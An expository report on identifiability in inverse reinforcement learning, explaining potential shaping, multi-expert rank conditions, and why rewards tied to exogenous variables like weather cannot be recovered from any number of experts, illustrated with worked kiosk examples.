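# Why exogenous variables keep rewards from being identified from expert behaviour

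## What is being inferred, and what makes a variable exogenous?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker wants from what the decision-maker does. An observer watches an expert, assumes that the expert chooses well by the expert's own standards, and looks for the reward function that explains the choices. However, many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Watching several experts in different surroundings can rule out many of these, sometimes leaving the reward uncertain only by an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. This is not possible when part of the situation is exogenous, meaning that it changes independently of what anyone does, as weather, market demand and river inflow do. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022)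 proved, for models with finitely many states and actions, that the observer cannot determine how much the experts value the exogenous part in itself, however many experts the observer watches.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in some state s. The decision-maker picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The decision-maker also receives a reward r(s,a) at each step, which is one number for each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, shrinks later rewards. For example, with γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its size.

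The transition probabilities and the discount factor make up the environment. The reward is separate because the hope behind IRL is that an expert keeps the same reward in a new environment.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the decision-maker can expect from there on. For a decision-maker who simply maximises reward, V satisfies an equation that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

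V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')|s,a] }

The expression in braces, usually written Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the equation has exactly one solution because discounting shrinks the error in any guess at V each time one applies the right-hand side to that guess.

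Most of the difficulty in identifying rewards arises because Q adds an action's immediate reward to the future rewards expected after it. The expert's choices depend on this sum, but the observer wants to infer only the immediate reward.

### Why anyone wants the reward

IRL infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Imitation learning is an easier alternative that copies the expert's policy without inferring the reward behind it. This may be enough if a machine is to do the same job in the same place.

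A copy of an expert's behaviour becomes inaccurate when the environment changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the conditions they face change, so a model built from the old rules mispredicts. Rawat and Rust give a Danish example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation, so the records contain hardly any behaviour under a low tax to copy. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rolland and colleagues similarly argue that assessing a tax on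 financial transactions requires knowing what investors want from trading, because their present trading policy is not enough to predict its effect.

Engineers infer rewards because it is often easier to show a machine a task than to write down a reward for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

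In all these cases, someone intends to use the inferred reward in a setting where no expert has acted. If the inferred reward is wrong, it can cause harm there that nobody would notice in the setting where the expert was observed.

### An expert whose choices carry more information

An expert who always takes the best action gives away very little. The observer learns which action came top in each state, but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all, since every action is then as good as every other. For this reason much of the theory assumes a slightly different expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

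E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the choice, −Σ π log π, which is zero when the expert always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally probable. The number λ > 0 sets how much the bonus weighs. This is the entropy-regularised expert, and three equations describe the solution:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')|s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where the sum runs over the actions

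π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

The value is now a softened maximum of the Qs. The expert takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions with higher probability. This expert is useful to theorists because the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Qs, divided by λ. How often the expert picks one action over another therefore measures how much better it is. As λ goes to zero, the expert becomes the ordinary maximiser again.

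A shopkeeper need not enjoy randomness to choose this way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the same choice probabilities arise if the shopkeeper maximises plain reward but each action also brings a small private gain or loss. The observer can't see these shocks, which are drawn afresh every time from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution). Econometricians have used this second model for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. When the scale of the shocks matches λ, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models. The form of the distribution is still an assumption that matters, since the step from choice frequencies to differences in Q depends on it.

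### What one expert leaves open

Suppose now that the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, γ, λ and the policy exactly, but not the reward. If the expert can get from every state to every other, the observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting actions and transitions in a long enough record. Any uncertainty about the reward that remains after that is not due to a lack of data.

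Taking logarithms in the equation for π and putting in the definition of Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')|s,a] − V(s)

and, solved for the reward,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')|s,a].

The observer knows π but not V. One might hope that only one V would fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that every V fits. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, however arbitrary, and put it in the place of V. There is then exactly one reward,

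r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')|s,a],

under which the observed policy is optimal and v is its value.

With this reward, Q(s,a) computed from v equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). When we substitute this into the value equation, exponentiating log π(a|s) gives back the action probabilities, which sum to one, so the right-hand side reduces to v(s). So v solves the equation, and because γ is below one, it is the only solution.

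With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The expert's policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the action probabilities there must add up to one. Even if we observed a single expert perfectly and forever, n × k − n × (k − 1) = n numbers would remain free, one for each state.

Two rewards that fit the same expert thus differ only through the choice of v. Subtract one from the other, write u for the difference between the two value functions, and the policy term cancels. What remains is

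u(s) − γ E[u(s')|s,a].

Adding a term of this form to a reward is potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), where the purpose was to speed up learning by paying a learner for progress without changing what it is best to do. (They wrote the term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference.) The reason it leaves the best policy alone is that the payments cancel along the way. On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra payments is

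u(s₀) − γu(s₁) + γu(s₁) − γ²u(s₂) + γ²u(s₂) − …

and everything disappears except u(s₀). The starting state is already there when the expert begins to choose, so the expert has no reason to act differently. If u is the same number c in every state, the term reduces to (1 − γ)c, a constant added to every reward. No observation of behaviour can ever exclude that constant, and so the best outcome in IRL is a reward identified up to a constant.

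Ng, Harada and Russell let the extra reward depend on the state that actually follows, and in that form it cancels in every environment. The recovered reward in the formula above, r(s,a), does not depend on the next state. It contains an average over next states, weighted by their probabilities in the expert's environment. If the same average is used in an environment with other probabilities, the extra reward no longer cancels. Cao and colleagues add that, for an entropy-regularised expert in one fixed environment, changes of this kind are the only ones that leave the policy unchanged, so the n free numbers describe the whole ambiguity.

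Observing a second expert with the same reward in a different environment can therefore help identify the reward, because a change to the reward now goes undetected only if it is potential shaping in both environments. How much this helps depends on what the actions can influence.

### Variables that run their own course

A state usually consists of several variables. Write it as s = (e, x). The variable e is exogenous if its next value depends only on its own current value:

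P(e'|e, x, a) = P(e'|e) for every x and every action a.

The remaining part, x, is endogenous if actions can influence it. Rolland and colleagues use this definition, which rules out only influence on e from actions and the rest of the state. An exogenous variable may still affect how the rest of the state evolves. It may also evolve differently in different experts' environments, for example if one expert works in a rainy place and another in a dry one. The expert may observe the variable and act on it, and the reward may depend on it too.

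Inventory control is the textbook example. A shop has a stock x and orders a quantity a, and customers then ask for a quantity e'. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the next stock is whatever is left, max(x + a − e', 0). Demand is exogenous because it affects the stock but does not depend on how much the shop orders. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) gives two conditions for treating variables as exogenous. Demand must be uncensored, meaning that the record contains what customers wanted and not just what they bought. Sales would not qualify, because they can never exceed the stock, which depends on orders. The price of a product is exogenous only if the shop does not set it.

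*Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) uses a wildfire simulator built to help managers at the US Forest Service decide, for each fire, whether to fight it or let it burn. Wind, humidity, rain, lightning and the place of ignition are exogenous, since neither the decision nor the condition of the forest changes them. The trees are endogenous, because a fire that burns today removes fuel for later ones. The simulator resamples its weather from 25 years of observations, and McGregor and colleagues treat each draw as independent of the last. This is a limiting case of the definition, which allows the next value to depend on the current one.

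For a reservoir operator, inflow is exogenous because it comes from rain and snowmelt upstream. The water level is endogenous because it depends on both inflow and the operator's releases. Stock prices are exogenous for an investor whose trades are too small to move them, but endogenous for a fund large enough to do so. In cloud computing, later customers' requests are exogenous because they do not depend on which server rack the operator assigns to an earlier customer's virtual machine. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, say that this independence holds "to a first-order approximation", which seems the right way to treat most of these examples. Whether a variable counts as exogenous depends on how small an influence must be before the modeller is willing to ignore it.

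"Exogenous" also has a different meaning in causal modelling, where it describes the causes that a model leaves unexplained, usually unmeasured background factors. In this report, an exogenous variable is part of the model and has its own transition probabilities, and both the expert and the observer see it. The wildfire work contains both kinds. Besides the weather that managers can see, McGregor and colleagues include a separate random input for all the remaining chance in how the landscape changes. That input is close to what a causal modeller would call exogenous. It is not part of the state, so the reward r(s,a) cannot depend on it directly, and it plays no role in the identification problem.

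*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives an earlier and slightly stricter definition, which also requires that the next values of e and x be independent draws once the current state and action are fixed. The shop above, as described, does not meet this requirement, because its next stock depends on the demand that arrives. The paper also considers rewards that split into two parts, one that depends only on the exogenous variable and one that may depend on everything. In its example, a mobile phone network's reward falls with every user who suffers low bandwidth. Much of that reward varies with the number of customers and the state of the atmosphere, which the operator does not control. Dietterich and colleagues wanted to remove this part because it is noise to a learner who receives the reward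 and is trying to find out which actions help.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer is not given the reward and must infer it from the expert's behaviour. The part of the reward in question here is the exogenous reward term, g(e), which is what the expert gains or loses from the exogenous variable e itself, apart from any effect e has on the consequences of an action.

### A kiosk in two towns

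A small invented example makes all this concrete; its figures are simple calculations from the definitions above. A kiosk keeper sells either in an open square or in a covered arcade. The weather each day is dry or wet. Every day the keeper chooses the pitch for the next day, before knowing what the weather will be. The state is today's weather together with today's pitch, which makes four states, and there are two actions. Weather is exogenous and the pitch is endogenous. The day's reward depends on where the kiosk stands and on the weather:

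| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 0 |
| Arcade | 2 | 2 |

The discount factor is γ = 0.5 and the weight on entropy is λ = 1. Two keepers share this reward and live in different towns. In town 1, a dry day follows a dry day with probability 0.9, and a wet day follows a wet day with probability 0.5. In town 2, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.7, whether it is dry or wet.

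With λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing the square (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the arcade) equal the difference in Q between the two actions. Today's reward is the same whichever pitch the keeper picks for tomorrow, so it cancels. What is left is half the expected difference in tomorrow's value between standing in the square and standing in the arcade. From tomorrow onwards the keeper has the same options at either pitch, so the two values differ only by tomorrow's reward. On a dry day the square is ahead by 4 − 2 = 2, and on a wet day it is behind by 2. Halving these gives +1 and −1, and therefore

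log-odds of the square = P(dry tomorrow) − P(wet tomorrow).

After a dry day in town 1 this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The other cases work in the same way:

| Probability of choosing the square | After a dry day | After a wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Town 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An observer in town 1 who knows the first row of this table and the town's weather still has four free numbers to choose, one for each state. The true values are 8.28 for the square on a dry day, 6.28 for the arcade on a dry day, 3.69 for the square on a wet day and 5.69 for the arcade on a wet day. With these values, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the rewards 4, 2, 0 and 2. But the observer does not know them and could equally set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy. After a dry day, this reward is −0.37 for choosing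 the square and −1.17 for choosing the arcade, and after a wet day it is −0.69 for either. Under this reward, the keeper gets nothing from selling in the sun or under cover and only likes certain choices after certain weather. It restates the keeper's behaviour in town 1 as a reward and fits that behaviour perfectly.

This reward does not explain the keeper's behaviour in town 2. It does not depend on where the kiosk will stand in what weather, so a keeper who had it would choose the square with probabilities 0.69 and 0.50 in any climate. The real keeper in town 2 chooses it with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, so an observer who has watched both towns can rule this reward out.

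## How much can several experts reveal when actions influence every variable?

In the kiosk example, watching a second town let the observer reject a reward that had fitted the first town perfectly. We can see how much several experts can rule out by treating a reward as a point in a space of |S| × |A| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The shaping terms u(s) − γ E[u(s')|s,a] that one expert leaves undetermined form a linear subspace of |S| dimensions, one for each free number u(s).

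A second expert with the same reward leaves open another flat space of |S| dimensions. If this expert faces other transition probabilities or has another discount factor, the second space generally lies at an angle to the first, because the same u now gives a different term. A change to the reward goes undetected only if it belongs to both spaces. With any number of experts, the undetermined part of the reward is the intersection of their spaces. This intersection always contains the constants, and at best it contains nothing else.

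With at least two actions, the space of rewards is large enough for two experts' spaces to overlap only in the line of constants that they must share. With exactly two actions, each expert's space has |S| dimensions inside a space of 2|S| dimensions. Two such spaces usually meet only in that line, much as two planes through the origin of a four-dimensional space usually meet only at the origin. With a single action, each expert's space fills the whole space of rewards, and the observer learns nothing because the experts have no choice of action.

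### A kiosk without weather

If every day is dry, the kiosk example can be solved by hand. The state is then just the pitch, square or arcade, and each day the keeper picks tomorrow's pitch. The square pays 4 and the arcade 2, as before. Two keepers share this reward but have different discount factors, 0.5 for the patient keeper and 0.25 for the impatient one. Choosing the square earns 2 more tomorrow than choosing the arcade, so the log-odds of choosing it are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the patient keeper and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the impatient one, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62. This variant is also invented, and its figures are calculated from the definitions.

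Suppose that the observer sees only these choices. Two quantities describe every reward that could explain them, apart from the constant. Let x be what the keeper gains by standing in the square today instead of the arcade, and y what the keeper gains from the act of choosing the square for tomorrow. The formula of Cao and colleagues for the rewards that fit a policy then gives one line for each keeper:

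patient keeper: y = 1 − 0.5x

impatient keeper: y = 0.5 − 0.25x

The patient keeper's behaviour alone fits any reward on the first line. For example, the keeper might like selling in the square (x = 2, y = 0), or might get nothing from the square and only like choosing it (x = 0, y = 1). The two lines cross only at x = 2 and y = 0, which is the true reward. The observer can tell the explanations apart because the impatient keeper gives less weight to tomorrow and also has a weaker preference for the square. If the keepers only enjoyed the act of choosing, patience would make no difference, and both would have log-odds of 1.

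This calculation assumes that the two discount factors are known. An observer who had to infer them from the same choices could suppose that they were 0.9 and 0.4. The lines would then be y = 1 − 0.9x and y = 0.5 − 0.4x, which cross at x = 1 and y = 0.1. That reward fits both keepers' choices just as well. When the experts' planning horizons are unknown, each guess at the discount factors may therefore lead to a different reward, so two experts are no longer enough to identify it.

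### The condition for two experts

Cao and colleagues stated in general when two experts are enough. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s')|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s')|s,a] for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. The left side is a shaping term in the first environment and the right side is one in the second, so a solution of the equation is a change to the reward that lies in both spaces. If one of the functions is constant, the other must be too. The condition therefore amounts to saying that the two spaces share only the constants. When it holds, either exactly one reward fits both experts, up to a constant, or none does. The second outcome is useful as well, because it tells the observer that the two people do not share a reward or do not choose in the way the model assumes.

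As it stands, the condition is hard to check, because it concerns all possible pairs of functions. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation on one matrix. They start from the fact that the two experts have the same reward, so that the formula for the reward must give the same result for both:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s')|s,a] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s')|s,a]

The observer knows the policies and the environments, and the unknowns are the two value functions v₁ and v₂, with |S| numbers each. For a given action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let I be the identity matrix. Collecting the unknowns on the left gives, for each action,

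(I − γ₁T¹ₐ) v₁ − (I − γ₂T²ₐ) v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

Writing these equations under one another for all the actions produces a linear system with |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| unknowns. The true value functions solve it, so the only question is whether anything else does. That depends on the rank of the stacked matrix, meaning the number of its rows that are not combinations of other rows. The result of Rolland and colleagues is that the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

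rank of the matrix with blocks [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ], one pair for each action = 2|S| − 1.

(The minus sign in front of the second block has gone, because reversing the sign of a column does not change the rank.)

The matrix has rank at most 2|S| − 1, one less than it would need to fix every unknown, because each row of a transition table adds up to one. As a result, raising v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) in every state raises both sides of the original equation by c, so the equation still holds. This change corresponds to adding c to every reward. If the rank is exactly 2|S| − 1, this is the only freedom left. If the rank is lower, some other pair of changes to v₁ and v₂ also preserves the equation, and it alters the reward by something other than a constant. The dimension of the intersection of the two experts' spaces is 2|S| minus the rank.

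For the two keepers without weather, the matrix is small enough to write out:

| Today's pitch, tomorrow's pitch | v₁ square | v₁ arcade | v₂ square | v₂ arcade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, square | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Arcade, square | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Square, arcade | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Arcade, arcade | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first and last rows add up to the same row as the two middle rows do, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1 and agrees with the two lines crossing at a single point.

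A third expert adds |S| columns for v₃ and a set of rows equating the third expert's reward with the first's. The matrix must then have rank 3|S| − 1, or m|S| − 1 for m experts. Adding an expert can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged, so three experts may be enough even when no two of them are.

One person can serve as several experts. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching someone whose environment changes over time while their reward stays fixed. They think this would suit economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. However, the person must treat each new environment as permanent. An investor who expects today's conditions to end soon is solving a different problem and follows a different policy, so the formulas above would give wrong results.

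### When only patience differs

Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors are an important special case, since it may be easier to find people who differ in patience than to find a second world. The transition tables T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are now the same table, Tₐ. If a reward change lies in both experts' spaces, the two functions behind it satisfy, after rearranging,

v₁ − v₂ = Tₐ (γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a.

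The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either. Therefore Tₐw, the expected value of w = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ in the next state, must be the same for every action. If only constant functions have this property, v₁ and v₂ are constant too, and the observer has identified the reward up to a constant. If a non-constant w also has it, the equations give non-constant v₁ and v₂, which define a change to the reward that leaves both experts' behaviour the same.

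Rolland and colleagues express this as a rank condition as well. Stacking the differences between the first action's transition table and each of the others must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. The discount factors must differ, but in theory the size of the difference does not matter.

A three-state example in their appendix fails this test. From any given state, both of its actions lead to the third state with the same probability and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between the first two. The difference between the two actions' transition tables therefore has rank 1, but the condition requires rank 2. A function that is 1 in the third state and 0 elsewhere has the same expected next value under both actions, so two experts who differ only in patience leave a second dimension of the reward undetermined. The third state is not exogenous in the sense defined earlier,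 because the chance of reaching it depends on the expert's current state. An expert in state 1, who reaches it with probability 0.3, could lower that chance to 0.2 by moving to state 2 first. Some influence over every variable is therefore not enough to meet the condition, which requires the choice of action to make enough difference to the very next state.

### Where the conditions hold

Rolland and colleagues first tested the rank condition on randomly generated transition tables with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 random cases, the rank was 35 (2 × 18 − 1), so two experts were always enough. Random tables are about the most favourable case, though, because every action changes the probability of practically every state. The result shows that the condition is easy to meet when the environment has no particular structure, but real environments usually have some.

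In Rolland and colleagues' second, more structured test, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. The move works as intended with probability 1 − α, and otherwise the agent lands on a random neighbouring square. A move into the wall leaves the agent in place. The reward depends on both the square and the move, with a penalty of 30 for going right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. They observed one expert with noise α = 0.4 and another with α = 0.2, both with a discount factor of 0.9. The rank condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The recovered reward also matched in this way when they kept the noise fixed and varied only the discount factor.

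One can work out why patience is enough on this grid. The noise is the same for every action, so it drops out of the differences between the transition tables. This leaves the requirement that w be equal on all the squares the agent can aim for from any given square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the four targets from an interior square all have the opposite colour, and linking these sets of targets across the board makes w equal on all squares of the same colour. At the edge, a move into the wall keeps the agent where it is, so w must also be equal on that square and its neighbours, which have the other colour. So w is constant over the whole grid, and the condition holds.

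The walls are essential. If the opposite edges of the board were joined, so that an agent leaving on the right came back on the left, every move would change the colour of the agent's square. The colour would then be an exogenous variable, and no behaviour could show how much the agent valued one colour over the other.

Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 10 states, 5 actions and random transitions. They first fitted a reward to one expert with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the expert's policy almost exactly but were wrong. When they added a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the fitted reward matched the true one up to a constant, apart from errors about a tenth as large as before. They attributed these remaining errors to the numerical search. In all these tests the observer knew the policies and transition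 probabilities exactly. The rank is much harder to judge when they are estimated.

### Choosing the environments

So far the observer could not choose the experts' environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design them. Their expert always takes the best action, and the reward depends only on the state. Each observation yields inequalities instead of equations, so the rewards that fit one experiment fill a solid region with flat sides. The observer again takes the intersection over all the experiments.

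An observer who can set the transition probabilities at will can start by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in its state or move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst one. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting α until the agent's choice flips, the observer can place the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of |S|/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

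The result leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined, as well as the constant, because an expert who always picks the best action behaves the same if all rewards double. The method also fails for an agent whose rewards are all equal, since such an agent may take any action. Amin and Singh treat such ambiguities as matters of representation, unlike those that a better experiment could remove.

They admit that such power over the environment is unrealistic. At the kiosk, it would mean offering the keeper a choice between a dry day and a wet one. They therefore also study an observer who must pick from a fixed list of environments. If the observer always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most rewards, this takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. In their simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one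 square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere, and the observer could change the grid only by adding walls. The best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Rolland and colleagues need only two environments, which seems very few by comparison. The difference comes mostly from the assumptions about the expert. Amin and Singh have to change the odds until the expert's choice flips to learn what can be read directly from how often an entropy-regularised expert makes each choice. If real people's choices are random in some other way, the information that makes two experts enough is partly an artefact of the model.

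### Deadlines and continuous states

A single expert can sometimes provide the same information as several. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, with deterministic transitions and a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions. Early in such a task, the expert's choices reflect rewards over many future steps. At the last step, they reflect only immediate rewards, provided the end state carries no reward of its own. The observer can therefore compare the same expert's choices over long and short horizons, much like comparing the patient and impatient keepers.

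This works in a deterministic task if, for example, the expert can stay put in the starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. It fails if the states fall into groups that the expert must pass through in a fixed rotation, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the next changes none of the expert's choices. The observer also needs records of many runs, because the expert has a different policy at each step.

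Some of this carries over to continuous states, where there are no finite tables to stack. Cao and colleagues study a position on a line, with actions that move it linearly, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward. Apart from the constant, one expert's behaviour leaves two numbers undetermined, and varying each gives a line of possible reward coefficients. A second expert's lines cross the first's at single points unless they are parallel. A different discount factor is enough to give them different slopes, at least when actions affect the position.

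*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for one expert to more general spaces. It proves that, in tasks with a deadline and rewards that may vary over time, behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the expert has zero probability of reaching. The theorem covers one environment at a time. With several experts, the undetermined part is still whatever their spaces have in common, but these spaces can have infinitely many dimensions, so comparing a rank with 2|S| − 1 no longer makes sense.

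## Why does no number of experts reveal what an exogenous variable is worth?

Two experts were enough to identify the reward up to a constant with random transition tables or a walled grid. But if any variable in the state is exogenous, no number of experts is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states made up of several variables, each with finitely many values. The result holds even if the exogenous variable affects how every other variable evolves, and even if it evolves differently in each expert's environment.

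Watching keepers in any number of climates won't show whether they like rain. This may seem odd, because the two kiosk keepers live in different climates, and comparing their choices let the observer reject a wrong reward.

### A payment that no choice can change

Suppose a keeper gets a bonus of 10, in money or in enjoyment of the rain, on every wet day, wherever the kiosk stands. A keeper who always sells in the square gets the bonus on the same days as one who always sells in the arcade or one who moves between them. The expected total of these bonuses depends on today's weather and the town's climate, which the keeper can't change. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected total, so whichever policy was best without it is still best. An observer who sees only the policy can't tell whether there is a bonus.

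In a rainier town the bonus adds up to more, but it still adds the same amount to every policy, so it gives the keeper no reason to choose differently.

*Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez, 2019) uses the same fact to reduce the computation needed for planning. Learning how a variable evolves normally requires picking a policy and observing what happens under it, and the result depends on the policy. Exogenous variables evolve the same way under every policy, so Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez can simulate them without picking one.

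### A separate potential for each expert

To turn this into a proof, take any function g that assigns a number to each value of the exogenous variable e. Let P be the table of transition probabilities for e in one expert's environment, and let γ be that expert's discount factor. Write u(e) for the expected discounted total of g from e onwards:

u = g + γPg + γ²P²g + … = (I − γP)⁻¹g

The total is finite because each row of P adds up to one. Multiplying g by P only averages its values, so no term can grow, and the powers of γ shrink towards zero. Splitting off today's g from the rest gives u(e) = g(e) + γ E[u(e')|e], or

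g(e) = u(e) − γ E[u(e')|e].

The right side is almost a shaping term. In a shaping term, however, the expectation may depend on the whole current state and on the action. Exogeneity closes this gap. Since P(e'|e,x,a) = P(e'|e), the expected value of u(e') is the same for every x and every a, and therefore

g(e) = u(e) − γ E[u(e')|e,x,a] for all e, x and a.

So g is potential shaping in this expert's environment, with a potential that depends only on e. Adding g to the reward therefore leaves the expert's policy unchanged, by the one-expert theorem of Cao and colleagues.

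The same argument works for any other expert. The transition table P and γ may be different, giving a different potential u, but the function on the left is still g. So g belongs to the undetermined space of every expert, and therefore to the intersection of these spaces, however many there are. If e has at least two values, g can take different values on them and so not be constant, which proves the result.

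Observing a second expert in a different environment ordinarily helps identify the reward, because one potential produces different shaping terms in different environments. A second expert doesn't help identify an exogenous reward term g, because each environment has its own potential that produces exactly g as its shaping term.

Rolland and colleagues prove the result differently, by looking for a vector that their stacked matrix turns into zero, besides the one that corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. They take an exogenous variable with two values and try a potential for expert 1 that is 0 in every state with the first value and 1 in every state with the second. For expert 2, they try a potential that is also constant for each value of the exogenous variable, with two unknown numbers. Requiring both potentials to produce the same change to the reward gives two equations for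 these two numbers. The equations have exactly one solution if their determinant is not zero, and it equals

(1 − γ₂)(1 + γ₂ − γ₂p₁ − γ₂p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities, in expert 2's environment, that the variable keeps its first or its second value. Both factors are positive because γ₂ is below one. So the vector exists, the rank is below 2|S| − 1, and the observer cannot identify the reward up to a constant.

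For the kiosk, the potential in town 1 is 0 on dry days and 1 on wet ones, and solving the equations gives 0.2 and 1.2 in town 2. These potentials change the reward in both towns by −0.05 on dry days and by 0.75 on wet ones. The determinant in the paper is that of I − γ₂P₂, the matrix whose inverse produces u, so both proofs depend on this matrix being invertible. Rolland and colleagues fix the potential for one expert and look for a match for the other, whereas the argument above fixes g and calculates a potential for each expert separately. This shows why the number of experts doesn't matter, and the argument works for any number of values of the exogenous variable. A remark in the paper extends its proof to these cases and adds that each further value brings another free constant.

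### The keeper who might like rain

In the kiosk example, the bonus of 10 raises the reward for a wet day from 0 to 10 in the square and from 2 to 12 in the arcade. The rewards for dry days stay at 4 in the square and 2 in the arcade. The original keeper does best on a dry day in the square, but a keeper who gets the bonus prefers any wet day to any dry one.

In town 1, the potential u is 1.25 on a dry day and 13.75 on a wet one. As a check, 1.25 − 0.5 × (0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 13.75) = 0, which is the bonus on a dry day, and 13.75 − 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 13.75) = 10, which is the bonus on a wet one. In town 2, the same calculation gives 3.75 and 16.25. The value of each state rises by these amounts:

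| Value of the state | Town 1, original | Town 1, with bonus | Town 2, original | Town 2, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, dry | 8.28 | 9.53 | 7.68 | 11.43 |
| Arcade, dry | 6.28 | 7.53 | 5.68 | 9.43 |
| Square, wet | 3.69 | 17.44 | 3.18 | 19.43 |
| Arcade, wet | 5.69 | 19.44 | 5.18 | 21.43 |

The choices stay the same. After a dry day in town 1, the bonus raises the value of choosing the square by 0.5 × (0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 13.75) = 1.25 and the value of choosing the arcade by the same amount, so the log-odds of the square are still 0.8 and its probability is still 0.69. The other three probabilities don't change either, for the same reason.

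The two rewards nevertheless disagree about something that matters to the keeper. Under the original reward, every state is worth more in town 1 than in town 2. With the bonus, every state is worth more in town 2, which has more rain. Perfect records of both keepers' choices therefore don't show which town either of them would rather live in. (A keeper who could move between the towns might show it, but the weather would then depend on the keeper's actions.)

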